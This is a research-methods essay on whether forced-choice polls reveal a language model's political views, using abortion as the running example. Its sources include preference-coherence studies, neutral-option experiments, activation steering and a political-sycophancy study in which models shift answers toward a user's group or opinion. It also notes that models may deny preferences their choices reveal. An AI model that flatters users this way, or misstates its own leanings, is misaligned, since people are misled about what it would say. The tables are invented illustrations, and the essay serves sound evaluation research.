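Suppose the model picks "legal in most cases" when a poll forces it to choose an answer on abortion, but writes a balanced article on the subject and, when advising voters, supports whichever side each one leans towards. A headline saying that the model favours legal abortion would describe its poll answers, but not its article or its advice.

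## What a forced answer says about a model's views

A model that favours legal abortion only when a poll forces it to choose may have a view that doesn't show elsewhere, or it may have no view. The table gives four interpretations of its choice of B, "legal in most cases", and the results that would support each.

| Reading | What happened when the model picked B | Results that would support it |
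|---|---|---|
| A held view | The model already had a position, and B reports it | The same side in every format, with every kind of user and in other tasks |
| A trained default | Training made B the assistant's usual answer when the prompt gives no other direction | The same side across wordings and orders, but another side after retraining or under other instructions |
| One character among many | The prompt called up a character who would say B | The side changes with cues about who is speaking |
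| Made up on the spot | No position existed until the question and its options produced one | The side changes with details that have nothing to do with abortion |

These readings can overlap. The trained default, for example, may itself be a character that training has made much likelier than the others.

### Answers that people make up on the spot

Survey researchers had the same problem with people. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) used a survey in which the same Americans were asked the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

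People's answers four years apart matched about as well as their answers two years apart, most clearly on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If people had slowly changed their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that some people had a fixed opinion on the power and housing question and the rest answered more or less at random. He later called such random answers "nonattitudes". Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can make answers unstable even when people do have opinions.

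John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) offered another explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They argued that most people have a mixture of considerations for and against a policy, and answer based on whichever come to mind at that moment. In a 1987 survey, people said what they were thinking about as they answered questions on subjects such as government services and job guarantees. Many mentioned considerations on both sides, and these people gave less stable answers when interviewed again. The theory also explains why an earlier question can change a later answer, since the earlier question affects which considerations come to mind.

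Converse's test does not carry over directly to models, because at a temperature of zero a model will usually repeat its answer to an identical prompt, even if it picks A for every question. Researchers therefore have to vary the prompt instead of the date. Many of the resulting changes in answers are systematic. For example, loaded vocabulary moves answers towards the side that uses it. That looks more like Zaller and Feldman's account than like random guessing. A preference for the letter A fits neither account well, because the letter is not a consideration for or against any policy.

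### Choices that fit a single ranking

If models made up each answer separately, their answers to different questions should not be consistent with each other. *Utility Engineering* tested this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. For each prompt, the models had to choose which of two outcomes they would prefer and reply with only "A" or "B". In most of the experiments, they answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They also saw each pair in both orders, and the study combined the counts.

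The study then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%.

As an invented example, suppose three policies have average values of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will prefer the first to the second in 84% of replies, the second to the third in 84%, and the first to the third in 98%, even if nobody has asked it about the last pair. If the model kept the first two preferences but preferred the third policy to the first, its preferences would be circular, and no set of values could fit them.

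The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately on pairs it had not been fitted to. Circular preferences fell below 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. GPT-4o's values stayed similar across seven languages, with different option labels, and when the question followed a long software log. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

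One part of the study used 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. Most models had similar preferences on these, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

These results are hard to explain if the model makes up each answer separately, but they do not show that the values are the model's own. A model that always predicted which outcome most people would call better would also produce a consistent ranking. Some of the 500 outcomes are also easy to rank, since almost anyone would choose a free kayak over an asteroid disaster.

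The order of the options can also affect the answer. When neither outcome clearly won in both orders, GPT-4o tended to choose option A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet option B, which the study treats as indifference. Averaging over the two orders removes this effect from the ranking, so a good fit to the averaged answers does not mean that single answers are reliable.

### What changed when models could stay neutral

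*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o seemed to value people's lives differently by nationality, trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from the lack of a neutral option. They had GPT-4o compare lives from the same 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

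Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct their answers in response to how researchers ask. But *Utility Engineering* had noted that a model may deny, when asked outright, having preferences that its choices reveal. On that view, "No preference" is a trained disclaimer, like "As an AI, I don't have opinions". The experiment cannot settle whether the forced choice or "No preference" is more informative. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not repeat the original analysis exactly.

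The effect of a neutral option also depends on the model and the task. When *Mind the Gap* tested preferences through practical scenarios, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly kept choosing a side, while the 8-billion-parameter Mistral models were neutral almost every time.

In other experiments, Khan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 international survey questions. They reversed the answer scale or asked for the answer's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore mistake a formatting effect for a cultural difference.

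They also had the models judge pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. The instability therefore appeared in a practical task as well as in direct questions about values.

Their third finding was that knowing one or two of a country's cultural values hardly helped to predict how it would be grouped on all six. This was true of the human data as well as the models' answers, so it is weaker evidence against models in particular. Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make such surveys fundamentally invalid.

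### Later tests of the same claim

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay consistent when an option becomes stronger. For example, a model that prefers a modest improvement in schools to a new park should also prefer a large improvement in schools to that park. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated outcomes.

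When choosing between two versions of the same outcome, the models picked the stronger one 97.3% of the time. Against the unrelated outcomes, however, the share of wins rose or held steady through all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best result, at 80.1%. Models did worst on personal freedom and religion, at about 40%. The study did not report on abortion separately, but the abortion dispute involves both.

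A single small dip is enough to fail this test, even though the choices followed a rising trend overall. But a model that gives all seven versions the same share of wins passes, although it has not responded to the improvement. Opus's curves were notably flat, which may have helped its score.

A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models. These rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and 92.1% when the options were political policies. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who could not see the outcome preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance.

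Text written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could write better when given a reason to. Their writing got worse when the prompt attached a plainly harmful outcome, so they were not simply ignoring the sponsor. The rankings therefore describe how the models choose, but the study found no sign that the models do better work for outcomes they rank higher. This is a demanding test of a political view, though, because a person who supports legal abortion might not translate a text any better to help that cause.

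Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, which supports *Utility Engineering*. Ajayi and colleagues found no such improvement with size, but they measured coherence differently. Wang and colleagues also found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions asking for an ethical judgment, so a model's most stable preference about an abortion question may be to answer a different question instead.

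### How many characters a model can play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot with a person playing twenty questions. The person thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. The chatbot never settles on an object but gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and many objects remain possible until the end. If the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

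In their account, the prompt also narrows down which character seems to be speaking, without selecting just one. As *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) points out, this makes it fairly safe to use human terms for a model, because they then describe a role. "It believes abortion should be legal" would describe the character in that conversation.

Instructions to play a Marxist or a supporter of laissez-faire change political scores greatly, but some characters are more likely than others. Röttger and colleagues point out that the role-play account was written mainly about models before assistant training, which gives a model default positions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that models told to answer as centrists scored close to where they scored with no role, even though their answers to individual statements leaned left and libertarian. The ordinary assistant thus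 resembles the model's version of a centrist.

When models play real people, their answers also vary less than those people's answers do. In Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's main comparisons, the policy preferences of simulated adults had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance of the real adults' preferences. Khan and colleagues found that when models were told to answer as people from a given country, their answers differed more from the human answers than the answers of people from different countries differed from one another.

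When the prompt assigns no role, a forced answer is therefore better described as the assistant character's default than as a random draw from every character the model could play. The trained-default and character readings of such an answer are largely the same, but they differ on what happens when the prompt contains information about a person.

### When the answer changes with the listener

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how two kinds of information about a user change a model's answer. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user. The study gave 13 models short news items with evidence for both sides of 450 disputes over the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Each model commented on an item in up to 200 words under four conditions:

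- with no information about the user
- with a description of the user's political group
- with a statement of the user's opinion, but no group
- with both

Three judge models scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The answers were free text and none were about abortion, so the scores do not apply directly to Pew's question.

All 13 models moved towards the politics of the user's group, even when the user gave no opinion. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved most, by as much as 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. The models that responded most to group membership tended to respond least to opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Llama 3.3 70B's scores differed by 10.3 points between users with left-wing and right-wing opinions, while Qwen3-32B's differed by 1.1. Kimi moved 5.2 points away from the user's opinion on the same measure. A test that varied only the user's opinion would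 have missed how strongly Kimi responds to the user's group.

When users gave both a group and an opinion, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, less than the sum of the two separate shifts. Five of the models also played a political character. The character changed their starting answers but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user moved those answers.

The study probably overstates how much the models guessed from a label. The descriptions came from Pew's typology of American voters and included political information, such as "Republican-aligned". The prompt also told the model that it was "providing an analysis for a user" with this background, which could be read as a request to tailor the comment. The judges' scores matched human ratings only moderately, with a correlation of 0.63 on a sample of 100 comments.

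Like models, people adjust what they say to their listeners, but a person's view can still show in what they do alone, for example in a voting booth. A model produces nothing without a prompt, and a prompt that leaves out the user is just another context, so there is no special reason to treat the model's answer to it as its real view.

The pattern across listeners is more useful. Take two invented models, scored on abortion from −10 (illegal) to +10 (legal).

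| | User who favours legal abortion | User who gives no view | User who opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| Model 2 | +7 | +5 | +3 |

Model 1 consistently agrees with the user, so its position on abortion changes with who is asking. DeepSeek came close to this pattern in Timoneda's audit. Model 2 adjusts its answers to the user by 2 points, but it leans towards legal abortion with everyone. If a "view" is a position that holds whoever is asking, only Model 2 has one. A forced-choice poll that gives no information about the user could record "legal in most cases" for either model, since Model 1 has to pick an answer.

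### What a model's internal activations add

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe on them, as Pradhan and colleagues did, then change the activations and see whether the output changes. This gives them evidence that does not depend only on what the model writes.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Position along this direction correctly ranks a pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, about 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right for 64.4% of tweets. The two measures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the activations contain more political information than the model's answers show.

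Tam then pushed the activations along this direction while the model completed 150 political sentences. For "Medicare for All would", pushing left produced praise for a "more equitable" system, and pushing right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". The method also made the model invent quotations from real politicians.

The control was imperfect. In Tam's published examples, every completion about repealing Obamacare opposed the repeal, whichever way the model was pushed. Removing the direction made a description of Bernie Sanders neutral but left other completions slanted.

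*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) applied a similar method to the Political Compass Test. It changed the output of a quarter of the attention heads in the same Llama model, and the average score moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the prompt. Changes derived from English text also shifted the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The model's answers across wordings and languages therefore have a partly shared internal cause, which is evidence against each answer being produced independently.

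These experiments do not show that the model holds a view. Any system that can tell Republican from Democratic writing needs some internal record of the difference, but it can have that record without favoring either party, just as a historian can describe both without belonging to either. Being able to push a model to the left or right also does not show which position it takes without that intervention.

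*Utility Engineering* comes closer, because its probes predicted the value that a model's own choices implied for an outcome, and did so better in larger models. Even there, the activations could represent how desirable people generally find the outcome. Pradhan and colleagues found a more direct link. When they changed activations tied to a model's own forced pick, the lean of its advice reversed in two of three models. Internal evidence is most useful for showing that a forced answer and some other behaviour have a common cause. Both studies of political stance used one small model from 2024, and outside researchers cannot run such tests on closed models.

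### How far a claim can reach

Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to make "local" claims about models, limited to the setting they tested. An example is "GPT-3.5 agreed with this statement when asked to pick one of four options", as opposed to the global claim "GPT-3.5 is left-wing". They also recommend testing models in the ways people actually use them and checking how much small changes alter the result. They describe opinions as "manifested in" models to avoid implying that a model has opinions as a person does.

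Taken to an extreme, this advice would make every result useless, because no future prompt will exactly match the tested one. Röttger and colleagues accept that consistent results from many different evaluations may support broader claims, though no finite number of tests can guarantee how a model will behave. They place the models they tested between having one stable character and having an unlimited number, and expect later models to be more stable.

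A claim about a model's views should therefore be only as broad as the range of tests behind it. If a model gives the same answer to ten paraphrases of one multiple-choice question, that supports a claim about how it answers that question. It is weak evidence of what the model would write in an essay, because a preference for the second option could produce all ten answers. Agreement between a poll, an essay and advice to users on both sides is stronger evidence, because these tests have different weaknesses. Researchers also need to state the model version, the language and the date.

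### Three results for the abortion question

The next table gives invented results for three models. The first two rows use Pew's question with the forcing instruction. The statements about a family that cannot afford another child are the matched pair that tests for acquiescence.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a "legal" option when those come first | 92% | 97% | 98% |
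| Picks a "legal" option when those come last | 35% | 94% | 96% |
| Agrees that abortion should be legal in this case | 81% | 90% | 93% |
| Agrees that abortion should not be legal in this case | 74% | 8% | 5% |
| Declines when the list has opt-out options | 70% | 88% | 12% |
| Articles that favour legal abortion, and that oppose it | 6% and 5% | 7% and 6% | 58% and 2% |
| Advice that favours legal abortion, to users who lean towards it and against it | 85% and 10% | 88% and 9% | 90% and 64% |

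Model A's majority answer reverses with the order of the options, and the model agrees with both a statement and its negation, as would be expected if it made up its answers on the spot. Averaging the two orders would give about 64% for "legal" and suggest a moderate leaning. But the results support at most the claim that, when required to choose, Model A gave answers that depended on the order and wording of the question, and showed no consistent position on abortion in these tests.

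Model B passes the same checks, so option order and acquiescence alone don't explain its forced answer. But it usually declines when it can. A researcher can write, "When required to choose, Model B consistently took the legal side, but its articles and advice did not lean that way." These results could come from a default that operates only in questionnaires or from a leaning that training keeps out of other replies. Tests of the model's activations might help to decide between the two.

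The researcher can report that this version of Model C leaned towards legal abortion across the polls, articles and advice tested in English, including in most of its advice to users who lean against legal abortion. That is good evidence of a default leaning that affects users. It is also the result we would expect if the model held a view, where "view" means only a stable tendency to take one side. The tests don't measure conviction or an understanding of what is at stake, which the word may also imply.
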